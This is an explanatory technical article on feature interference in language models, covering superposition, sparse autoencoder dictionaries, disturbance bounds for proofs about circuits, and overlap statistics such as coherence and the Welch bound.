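# Measuring feature interference in trained language models

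## What feature interference is and why a proof needs it measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its internal vectors represent properties of the text, called features, such as the language of a passage or the mention of a dog. A trained model appears to represent many more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap, and a measurement of one also picks up others. This contribution from other features is called feature interference, or cross-talk. It complicates mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts, and it is an obstacle to any proof about one part of a network that leaves the rest unanalysed.

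### Activations and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, computes many intermediate vectors, called activations. The network carries one vector per token through all its layers. This vector starts as an embedding, a fixed vector for that token, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

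Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result (each entry is a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix. Both sublayers take their input from the stream through a linear map, which is called reading, and add their output back through another, which is called writing. Most models also rescale the vector before each reading, though the simplest accounts omit this step.

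The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons communicating through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, while a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the neurons in the first 25 layers of a 50-layer transformer outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and all of them communicate with later layers through the stream.

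### Features as directions

The usual account of how a vector can hold many properties at once is linear. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ in activation space and a value fᵢ, which says how active the feature is on the current input. The activation h is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its value:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here d is the number of features and m is the number of dimensions of h. Word embeddings gave an early hint of this structure. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Only the step from feature values to activation needs to be linear. Whether a passage is in French is a complicated nonlinear function of its tokens, but the model can still record the answer along a single direction. For a trained network, the equation is still a hypothesis and at best approximate,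 so careful versions add an error term for whatever the listed features don't describe.

A space of m dimensions can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions, and a text can be about far more than m things. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that language models can refer to many more place names than their residual streams have dimensions. If each name has its own direction, some of the directions must overlap. Using overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

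Superposition works because features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. Few passages mention any given town, so two towns whose directions overlap interfere only when a passage mentions at least one of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When features were often active, the networks kept the most important ones on perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, on directions that overlapped. The experiment shows that training can produce superposition, but the paper says it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

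*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines superposition by the directions of features rather than by the neurons, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated features and this can happen without superposition. For example, two features on perpendicular directions can be rotated by 45 degrees so that every neuron responds to both, but their directions stay perpendicular and neither feature interferes with the other. The survey adopts two conditions from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026): the directions overlap, and a single decoder can still recover every feature to within a stated tolerance.

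### What a readout returns

A readout is an operation that recovers a feature's value from an activation. The simplest one takes the dot product of h with the feature's own direction. If all directions have length one, substituting the sum for h gives

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), where the sum runs over every j other than i.

The first term is the value we want, and the second is the interference. Each other feature contributes its value times its overlap with wᵢ. If the directions have length one, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them. A feature with value 3 and overlap 0.1 shifts the readout by 0.3, and a feature with value zero does not shift it, however large the overlap.

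The total depends on whether the contributions cancel or add up. Suppose a hundred other features are active at value 1, and each has an overlap of either 0.05 or −0.05 with wᵢ. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.5 in magnitude. If all the signs agree, it is 5. Which case occurs depends on which features are active together, so a list of overlaps is not enough to determine the total.

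The model need not read along wᵢ either. A neuron has its own vector of input weights, v, and receives fⱼ (v · wⱼ) from each feature j, plus whatever v picks up from the leftover term. For a neuron, interference is the part of this input that comes from features other than the one it detects, so two neurons can read the same activation and have quite different interference.

### Three directions in a plane

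Overlap can be harmless on some inputs and cause serious errors on others. In a small example, three directions of length one lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so each pair has overlap −½. Elhage and colleagues found this triangle among the arrangements their toy networks learned, and Shi and colleagues use it as a worked example. Feature values are zero or positive, and the readout takes the dot product with each direction and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

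| Feature values | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, ½, 0 | ¾, 0, −¾ | ¾, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readout is exact, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two features are active at full strength, the readout gives each at half its value. If one is half as strong as the other, the readout for the weaker one is zero. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is the zero vector. An input with no active features produces the same vector, so no readout can tell the two inputs apart.

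How much this matters depends on the inputs. If each feature is active independently on one input in a hundred, all three are active together on one in a million. A test on ordinary data would almost never reveal the failure, but a proof covering every combination of feature values would have to account for it.

### Dictionaries, circuits and ablations

In a trained language model, unlike in the toy case, nobody knows the feature directions in advance, so researchers estimate them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network trained to rebuild the model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a learned direction and adds up the results to approximate h. The learned directions form a dictionary. The units in the list are called latents, and each latent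 is an estimate of a feature.

A transcoder has the same layout, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP's computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders because an SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to follow the path from one feature to the next through an MLP. *Circuit Tracing* extends the idea to a single "cross-layer" transcoder that replaces the MLPs throughout the model.

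A circuit is a subset of a model's components that is hypothesized to carry out one task. The components may be attention heads (the parallel units of an attention sublayer), neurons, or latents, and the circuit includes the connections between them. Researchers usually test such a hypothesis by ablation. They remove a component, or replace its activation with a fixed value such as zero or its average, and measure what changes. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it and check whether the model can still do the task.

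Ablation works on single connections too. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer in which the largest direct connection from the token "IN" to a possible next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection appears to be a by-product of passing many connections through a narrow residual stream. The researchers test whether such a connection helps or harms the model by deleting it and comparing prediction error before and after.

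### What a proof has to assume about the rest of the network

A formal proof about a neural network covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones. Programs called verifiers can produce such proofs for small networks. They pass the whole set through the network and compute, at each layer, a region that contains every possible result. If the final region contains no forbidden output, the proof succeeds. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports that for a language model these regions soon become too loose to be informative. The whole model may also be too large for a single verifier query.

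The natural approach is to prove something about a single circuit and replace the rest of the network with an assumption. The input to a component in the circuit can be written as s + e, where s comes from the circuit's own features and e comes from other features that overlap the component's reading direction and from anything the dictionary fails to describe. The proof first establishes a disturbance bound, a number B such that the size of e never exceeds B on any input in the set. It then shows that the circuit behaves correctly for every s it can receive and every e no larger than B. This second step involves only the circuit. Without the bound, the proof covers only a circuit with nothing else in the stream, and no such circuit exists.

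In the triangle example, suppose we want to prove that a component switches on whenever feature 1 has value 1, and the component switches on when its readout exceeds 0.5. If features 2 and 3 can each take any value from 0 to 1, the interference ranges from −1 to 0, so the readout can fall to 0 and the claim is false. If the values of features 2 and 3 never add up to more than 0.8 on the inputs in question, the interference is never below −0.4, so the readout stays at 0.6 or above and the claim holds. The directions are the same in both cases, so the proof depends entirely on what is known about which features occur together. Overestimating B keeps the proof valid, but if the overestimate is too large, the bound is too loose to prove the claim.

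Ordinary ablation tries only one or a few replacement values for everything outside the circuit, so it does not establish the assumption. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead require the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance of the full model's for every set of activations that the rest of the network can produce over a continuous region of inputs. Their condition limits the change in the output rather than the size of e, but it covers the same disturbances. In their tests on small image classifiers, circuits found by zero or mean replacement met the condition in only 33 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. For language models, Ladner and Althoff propose a chain of local proofs in which the possible outputs of each block must fall inside the set of inputs assumed for the next, but they have not yet completed the chain for a whole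 model.

A related problem arises in informal explanations. An explanation of the model's behaviour on one prompt can leave out connections that had no effect there, but an explanation meant to hold for all prompts must account for whether those connections ever matter. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider spurious connections of the "utions" kind a central obstacle to generalising from one prompt to all prompts, and say they work prompt by prompt mainly to avoid them.

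### Average, effect and worst case

The amount of interference can mean three different numbers: the average interference on text, its effect on behaviour, or its worst case over a set of inputs.

The average is the typical size of the unwanted term in a readout over a sample of ordinary text. It depends on the text as well as on the directions, and it can be small even when the readout fails completely on rare inputs. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features are stored in opposite directions along a single dimension, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently on with probability p. A ReLU readout is correct unless both features are on, in which case it outputs zero for both. It still recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99 per cent at p = 0.01.

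The effect on behaviour is the change in the model's predictions that the interference causes. A large disturbance may have little effect because other contributions outweigh it or the nonlinearity removes it. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is the largest of its kind from that token, but its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the token's most effective connections. A small disturbance can have a large effect if it pushes a component across a threshold. Measuring the effect requires an intervention, and the result, like the average, is established only for the inputs tried.

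A disturbance bound limits the largest interference that any input in the stated set can produce, and so also limits the average over that set. A small average doesn't guarantee a small worst case, and neither does a small maximum in a sample, even one of a billion tokens, because some untested input may align the contributions so that they add up. An adversary would look for such inputs, and Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. A search for bad inputs gives a lower bound on the worst case, but only a proof can give an upper bound. The true value lies between the two, and the gap may come from a weak search, a loose proof, or both.

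## Choosing the features to measure between

A neuron's input on a given token is a fixed number, but how much of it counts as signal and how much as interference depends on the choice of features. Suppose a neuron detects dogs and also receives a large input when a passage mentions a puppy. The puppy's contribution is interference if the list of features has separate entries for "dog" and "puppy", but signal if one entry covers both. Measured interference therefore depends on the list of features as well as the model, so the first decision is where the list comes from.

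### Tokens, logits and probes

Tokens have the clearest meaning. The weights contain an embedding for every input token and a vector for every logit, the score from which the model computes a possible next token's probability, so researchers can all use the same directions without estimating them. The spurious connection from "IN" to "utions" runs from a token to a logit, so it is clear what it connects. But in a deep model, tokens and logits are only the input and output of the computation, and most properties of interest, such as the language of a passage, are neither. A token can also combine several properties. For example, the embedding of "lion" may carry both "animal" and "starts with L".

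For other properties, a researcher can train a linear probe, which is a classifier that predicts a labelled property from the activation. The labels define what the probe is meant to detect, and the researcher can measure its accuracy on held-out examples. But a property can be readable from an activation without the network using it, so Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature, while claims near the top require an intervention. Probes also cover only the properties that someone has labelled, so summing interference over them leaves out interference from all other features.

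Probes can also give misleading measurements of overlap because a probe's weight vector is a reading direction, which can differ from the direction along which the model writes the feature. Let two feature directions of length one, w₁ and w₂, have overlap c. Within the plane they span, the vector that reads feature 1 and picks up nothing from feature 2 is proportional to w₁ − c w₂, and the vector that does the reverse is proportional to w₂ − c w₁. The cosine between these two vectors is −c. Treating ideal probes as feature directions therefore gives the overlap the wrong sign, and the sign determines whether contributions add up or cancel. Subtracting the average activation without the property from the average with it comes closer to the writing direction, but the result includes whatever else tends to accompany the property.

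### Learned dictionaries and weight components

Training an SAE requires no labels, so it can supply directions for tens of thousands of features at once that nobody has named. Each latent has a decoder direction, which estimates the feature direction, and an encoder vector, which is a reading direction like a probe's. Overlaps between features should therefore be measured with the decoder directions, and a latent's response to other features with its encoder vector.

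Transcoders are convenient for finding interference in the weights, because the dot product of one latent's decoder vector and a later-layer latent's encoder vector gives the direct connection between the two. However, this measures interference in the transcoders, which describes the original model only to the extent that the transcoders compute the same thing in the same way.

Parameter decomposition, another family in the survey by Shi and colleagues, splits the trained weights into components, so its units are pieces of the computation rather than directions in the activations. This makes it attractive for a proof about a circuit, which is also a claim about computation. But the recovery tests described below used SAEs, so they provide no direct evidence about weight components or transcoders.

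### Tests against known directions

The cleanest test of a dictionary uses artificial activations built from directions the researchers chose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated such activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. In one version, all directions are active equally often, with about 20 active at a time. In the other, the frequencies vary by a factor of about 20,000, which is closer to the long tail of rare latents found in practice. The dictionaries matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

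The researchers compared four SAE designs. TopK keeps the k largest latent values on each sample and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so the number per sample varies. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero when its value is below that latent's trained threshold. A Matryoshka SAE is a series of nested dictionaries, in which the earliest latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own.

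| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, uneven frequencies | Mean best cosine on SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.64–0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% | 0.32–0.49 |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0.44–0.50 |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 0.31–0.38 |

With equal frequencies, the three designs other than TopK explained about 0.67 of the variance, but for BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8. With uneven frequencies, all four designs explained about 0.71 of the variance, and almost all the directions they recovered were among the most frequent. The last column comes from the same team's runs on a separate benchmark, at L0 settings of 20 and 100.

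In this setup, random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so with 20 other features active, the interference in a readout is nearly half the value of a typical feature. Recovering features may be easier in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, but the artificial features are independent, and correlations between real features make recovery harder.

The separate benchmark, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), addresses both points. It places 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, where each direction's largest overlap with another averages about 0.15. Some features are correlated, and many belong to hierarchies in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real dictionaries to be narrower than the set of true features.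 They scored each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature using F1, which combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it detects. The best dictionaries reached about 0.88. Supervised probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974, which shows that a linear readout could detect those features.

The two teams disagree about Matryoshka dictionaries, which had the best directions in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs and the worst in those of Korznikov and colleagues on the same benchmark. Their settings and scores differ, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main comparison did not include plain TopK, so the ranking of designs is unsettled. Both teams agree that explained variance is a poor guide to the directions. The most striking example is the Matching Pursuit SAE, which selects latents one at a time and subtracts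 each contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery of the true features fell, because the dictionary was fitting the overlaps between features. A researcher who picks the dictionary with the best reconstruction may therefore pick a bad one when interference is strongest.

### Dictionaries with random directions

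On real activations, researchers usually judge a dictionary by indirect scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the synthetic benchmark to check whether some of these scores agree with the ground truth. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether dictionaries with random parts could score just as well. Their main experiments used dictionaries with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions.

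There are three controls. The first freezes the decoder at its random initial directions and trains only the encoder. The second freezes the encoder and trains only the decoder. The third, called soft-frozen, lets the decoder directions change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial direction. The results below are for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160. In the probing test, a classifier uses a single latent as input. In the editing test, changing latents should alter one fact about a city, such as its country, and leave other facts unchanged.

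| Dictionary | Explained variance | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In automated interpretability, one language model describes a latent from passages that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which passages in a test set will activate it. The best control scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for trained dictionaries. Both this control and the one that matched the editing score had soft-frozen decoders.

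The soft-frozen decoder's directions can still move substantially from their random starting directions. A direction with cosine 0.8 to its starting point has a remaining component of length 0.6, which can point toward a true feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature would be far above chance. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces that possible cosine to about 0.3, and the editing score then falls only to 0.68. The result is best read as evidence that these scores tolerate very inaccurate directions.

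Fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance than the controls in all 30 comparisons, across two models and three layers. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of the 30 and at editing in 20. The table shows large gaps in explained variance and editing between fully trained dictionaries and those with fully frozen decoders. But in the other two layers tested, trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing and the controls scored only slightly lower, so the two were hard to tell apart on that test.

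Inaccurate directions are a serious problem for measuring interference. Overlaps between soft-frozen latents come largely from their random starting points, yet a dictionary of these latents passes the interpretability and editing tests, so passing those tests can't validate a table of overlaps. Ordinary training may have a milder form of the same problem. In one JumpReLU run, most decoder directions had moved little by the time explained variance reached 0.80 (its final value was 0.86).

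### Chess and Othello

Board games offer a middle ground between artificial data and language. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on two small language models that predict the moves of chess and Othello games. The models receive only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that linear probes can read the board from their activations. The board gives a list of properties with exact meanings, 768 of them for chess, such as "there is a knight on f3".

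For each property, the researchers recorded the F1 of the latent that detects it best. They call the average of these scores coverage. For chess, coverage was 0.48 for the best dictionary and 0.98 for linear probes. For Othello, it was 0.52 and 0.99. Many latents detect a property partially, so a coverage of 0.48 doesn't mean that the dictionary found 48 per cent of the properties.

For a second score, the researchers selected latents that identified some property with at least 95 per cent precision and predicted the property whenever any of them fired. This recovered the chess board with an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for probes. Many latents therefore detect a piece reliably but only in some positions, and no single latent covers the whole property. Someone measuring interference between two such properties would have no single pair of latents to compare.

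Unlike the interpretability scores, scores on these tests depend strongly on what the model has learned. SAEs trained on a chess model with random weights had a coverage of 0.11 and a board score of 0.01. The SAEs used standard and gated designs, so the gap between SAEs and probes may differ for newer designs.

### How a flawed dictionary distorts the estimate

In feature splitting, a dictionary has several latents for one feature of the model. Suppose two latents stand for the same feature and their directions have cosine 0.95. If both fire and share the feature's value of 1 equally, each appears to receive 0.475 of interference from the other, almost as much as its own activation of 0.5. If they fire on different passages, the readout of the inactive latent picks up 0.95 from the active one. The true interference is zero in both cases. Counting only pairs that are active together removes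 the second error but leaves the first. Splitting also makes any measure based on the largest overlap unreliable, since one duplicate pair can push the coherence of a whole dictionary towards 1.

Absorption occurs when a specific latent takes over part of a general one's role. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a "starts with L" latent that doesn't activate on "lion" because the "lion" latent already covers the first letter. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as perpendicular unit vectors. The "lion" latent then points along their sum, and its cosine with the "starts with L" latent is 0.71, although the true overlap is zero. Absorption therefore leads to overestimates of overlap. It can also lead to underestimates of how much "starts with L" leaks into other features, because the leak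 on "lion" is assigned to a different latent.

A narrow dictionary can err in the opposite way by merging correlated features into one latent, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call hedging. If the second feature also has its own latent, the two latents overlap more than the features do. If the second feature has no latent of its own, its contribution counts as part of the first feature's value, and the estimate omits that interference. The estimate also omits interference from any feature the dictionary misses entirely, because that feature's contribution goes into the unexplained remainder or into other latents. Dictionaries miss mostly rare features, so the average on ordinary text may change little, but the worst case, which is needed for a proof, can change a great deal.

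Seed instability can bias interference measurements in either direction. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, two runs shared 30 per cent of their latents. In the smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,000 latents, two runs shared 42 per cent, and across nine runs about 35 per cent of the latents in a dictionary appeared in no other. Larger dictionaries had a smaller share of latents in common.

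These counts treat two latents as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. This is a very loose threshold for measuring interference. A third direction that overlaps one of the two latents by 0.1 could overlap the other by anything from −0.64 to 0.78. The extremes are unlikely in a high-dimensional space, but a match doesn't guarantee that the overlaps will agree.

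Some of the disagreement between seeds is systematic. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Removing the unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. ReLU dictionaries had under 1 per cent unstable latents but explained less variance at similar sparsity.

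The unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern artificially by placing 20 features in a shared two-dimensional plane. The dictionaries recovered the plane but divided it differently with each seed. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

The finding suggests measuring the total contribution of the unstable latents' subspace to a neuron. This is more robust than the overlap between two unstable latents, which depends on the seed, because it does not depend on how a dictionary divides the subspace. The size of the contribution is at most the length of the neuron's reading vector projected onto the subspace times the length of the activation projected onto it. For GPT-2 this bound would probably be loose, because the unstable latents' effective number of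 dimensions was about 60 per cent of that of the whole space.

### Checks to run first

A researcher should compute an interference figure for dictionaries trained from several seeds and report the spread. Reporting how closely the dictionaries match also helps. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures of this: the average cosine between each latent and its nearest counterpart, the fraction of latents whose nearest counterpart has a cosine above 0.7, and a stricter count that requires the encoder and decoder to give the same match. If the figure is steady only among latents that reappear across seeds, the researcher should say so and report the rest as a subspace total.

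Varying the dictionary's width tests for splitting and hedging. If the interference estimate grows with width, the cause could be duplicate latents from splitting or additional real features, since a wider dictionary adds both. Merging latents that have nearly identical directions and similar connections helps to tell these causes apart. If the estimate no longer grows with width after merging, splitting was probably the cause.

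For the random-dictionary control, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions on the same data with the same settings and comparing each score separately. The researcher should also compute the interference figure for each version. If a frozen decoder gives the same figure as the trained one, the figure may reflect only the number of latents and dimensions. A dictionary trained on a randomly initialized model is a separate control that tests whether the structure comes from the model's training. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable fraction collapsed on such a model, while automated interpretability scores could remain high.

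The most direct way to check an interference estimate is against a basis whose meaning is known, where one exists. On a synthetic benchmark, the researcher can calculate the true interference from the known directions and compare it with the estimate from the latents. In a board-game model, probes for the squares and pieces can be used similarly, as long as the comparison uses what each probe picks up from the other properties rather than the cosine between probe vectors. In a language model, the direct connections from tokens to logits are available without a dictionary. If an estimate fails in these cases, there is little reason to trust it for features whose meaning is unknown.

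## How far feature directions overlap, and how much interference that causes on text

A researcher can calculate the overlaps between a dictionary's feature directions without running the model on any text. The interference these overlaps cause is harder to determine because it also depends on which features are active and how strongly.

### Total overlap and its minimum

The d feature directions, each of length one, form the columns of a matrix W with m rows. The entry in row i and column j of the Gram matrix WᵀW is the overlap cᵢⱼ = wᵢ · wⱼ, so the diagonal entries are all 1 and the others are the pairwise overlaps between different features in the dictionary.

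The simplest summary is the total squared overlap, the sum of cᵢⱼ² over all i ≠ j. When the number of directions, d, exceeds the number of dimensions, m, this total is at least d(d − m)/m. Shi and colleagues derive the minimum from the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. The eigenvalues add up to d, the sum of the diagonal, and at most m of them are nonzero. The squared entries of the matrix add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues equal d/m and the rest are zero. That sum is d²/m, and subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves d(d − m)/m. The triangle from the toy models reaches this minimum of 1.5, since its six off-diagonal entries are each −½ and their squares add up to 1.5.

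Random directions come close to the minimum total squared overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the total for d directions is about d(d − 1)/m. The Gemma-2-2B dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues have 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, or 32 latents per dimension. At this size, each latent's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least 31 on average, compared with 32 for random directions. Training therefore can't lower the total much below the random level, though it can easily raise it by spreading the directions less evenly.

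The full Gram matrix of such a dictionary, WᵀW, has more than five billion entries, but a researcher can compute the sum of their squares without building it. The squared entries of WWᵀ, which has only 2,304 rows and columns, have the same sum.

### The largest overlaps

A dictionary can have a low total even if a few of its overlaps are very large, so it is useful to also measure coherence, the largest |cᵢⱼ| for any pair of directions. The largest squared overlap is at least as big as the average one, so the minimum total implies a minimum coherence of √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))), the Welch bound. A dictionary reaches this bound only if all its overlaps have the same size. Five directions spaced evenly around a plane have the minimum total of 7.5, but their coherence is 0.81, above the Welch bound of 0.61. This is because directions two steps apart overlap much more than neighbours do.

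For a dictionary of the Gemma shape, the Welch bound is 0.0205, almost the same as the typical overlap of two random directions, 0.0208. The largest overlap among all 2.7 billion pairs of random directions would be about 0.13. A coherence several times the Welch bound is therefore normal even for random directions, and is not evidence of an effect of training.

*Superposition Without Interference* (2026) gives a family of Welch bounds, which limit the averages of higher even powers of the overlaps and so put more weight on large overlaps. The fourth-power bound excludes nothing until d passes m(m + 1)/2, or about 2.7 million directions here. The paper also defines "mean self-coherence" as the average squared overlap, so readers may need to check which quantity a published coherence refers to.

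An SAE encoder that works in a single pass is guaranteed to find the active features only when coherence is small. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the concepts in natural data may be too coherent for such an encoder. Coherence can also be a misleading summary of a learned dictionary, because a single pair of duplicate latents makes it high even if the other latents overlap little.

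The mean maximum cosine is more robust. It is the largest cosine between each direction and any other, averaged over the dictionary. Its random baseline is well above zero because the largest of many random cosines is much larger than a typical one. The formula √(2 ln d / m) slightly overestimates this baseline. For the Gemma shape, the actual value is about 0.09, more than four times the typical overlap of a random pair. The baseline also depends a little on whether the maximum is taken over signed or absolute cosines.

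### A feature's share of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues define a statistic for single features, called feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one, and the sum includes j = i. For directions of length one, Dᵢ is the reciprocal of 1 plus the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all the others. A feature perpendicular to every other feature has a dimension to itself, so Dᵢ = 1. In an antipodal pair, two features point in opposite directions, so each has Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = ½. Each feature has Dᵢ = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ in the triangle and Dᵢ = ⅖ in the pentagon.

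Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions at varying levels of sparsity. The fraction of a dimension each feature occupied clustered at ¾ (tetrahedra), ⅔, ½, ⅖ and ⅜ (square antiprisms), with few features in between. The researchers thought the pattern might be "too elegant to be true" and at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

Shi and colleagues show that Dᵢ equals the capacity that Scherlis and colleagues define in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022). The capacities of all features add up to at most m, so Dᵢ describes how a fixed number of dimensions is divided among features. Scherlis and colleagues also found that, in a toy model with independent features and a quadratic loss, sharing dimensions lowers the loss only if the features' kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a Gaussian. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a feature's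 values are, and it is usually much higher than 3 for sparse features.

In a dictionary with 32 latents per dimension, the average share is at most 1/32, or 0.031, and random directions give about 0.030. At this size, a near-copy of a latent also has little effect on its dimensionality. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 raises the denominator only from about 33 to 34, although it largely determines the coherence. Reporting both statistics therefore covers both many small overlaps and near-duplicates.

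### Real dictionaries beside random directions

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compares SAEs from a fine-tuning study to those in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma models. For each of 16,384 latents, it reports the largest cosine with any Gemma Scope latent, in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The mean of these maxima is about 0.071, which the paper describes as slightly above a random baseline of approximately zero. That baseline is the expected cosine of a single random pair, but the expected maximum over thousands of pairs is higher. The right-hand column below gives the corresponding values for random directions, assuming the Gemma Scope dictionaries also have 16,384 latents.

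| Statistic | Measured | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Median largest cosine | 0.066–0.067 | 0.066 |
| Mean largest cosine | 0.070–0.071 | 0.066 |
| Latents with a match above 0.3 | 0.2–0.6% | none |
| Mean angle between leading 256-dimensional subspaces | 72–75° | about 77° |

The typical latent is no closer to its best match than chance predicts. However, a small group of latents have closer matches than chance predicts, which raises the mean, and the subspaces in which the dictionaries vary most are slightly more aligned than chance predicts. A comparison with zero could not separate these effects from the overlap expected by chance.

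Comparisons within a single dictionary appear to be rarer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) plots all pairwise cosines in dictionaries trained on several layers at once, alongside the normal distribution with variance 1/m that random directions would give. The measured distribution has slightly heavier tails and sits slightly to the right, so large cosines and positive cosines are both a little more common than among random directions.

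An excess of pairs in the tail often comes from latents with nearly the same function. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares decoder directions between two GPT-2 dictionaries, with 768 and 1,536 latents, and finds that similarity in direction correlates with similarity in activations among pairs with a cosine above 0.5 (R² = 0.87). Such pairs within one dictionary would suggest feature splitting rather than interference.

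Cosines that exceed chance by less are harder to interpret. The same paper shows a latent in the larger dictionary that has no counterpart in the smaller one, and its nearest neighbours have a cosine of about 0.3 with it. That is low for a match, but more than eight times the typical cosine of a random pair in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Either absorption or the model placing related features near each other can produce such a value.

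The feature directions may also occupy only part of the space. Random directions confined to 60 per cent of the dimensions would have a typical overlap about 1.3 times as large as random directions in the full space, even if no particular features were related.

Finally, the dictionary may represent different values of one quantity as separate features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a small network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 American cities. A linear probe on the network's city embeddings could predict the coordinates of cities it had not seen, with an R² of 0.98. If each city were treated as a feature, nearby cities would overlap heavily, but these overlaps encode their relative positions. Keeping only the directions for the coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing them reduced it to 22 per cent.

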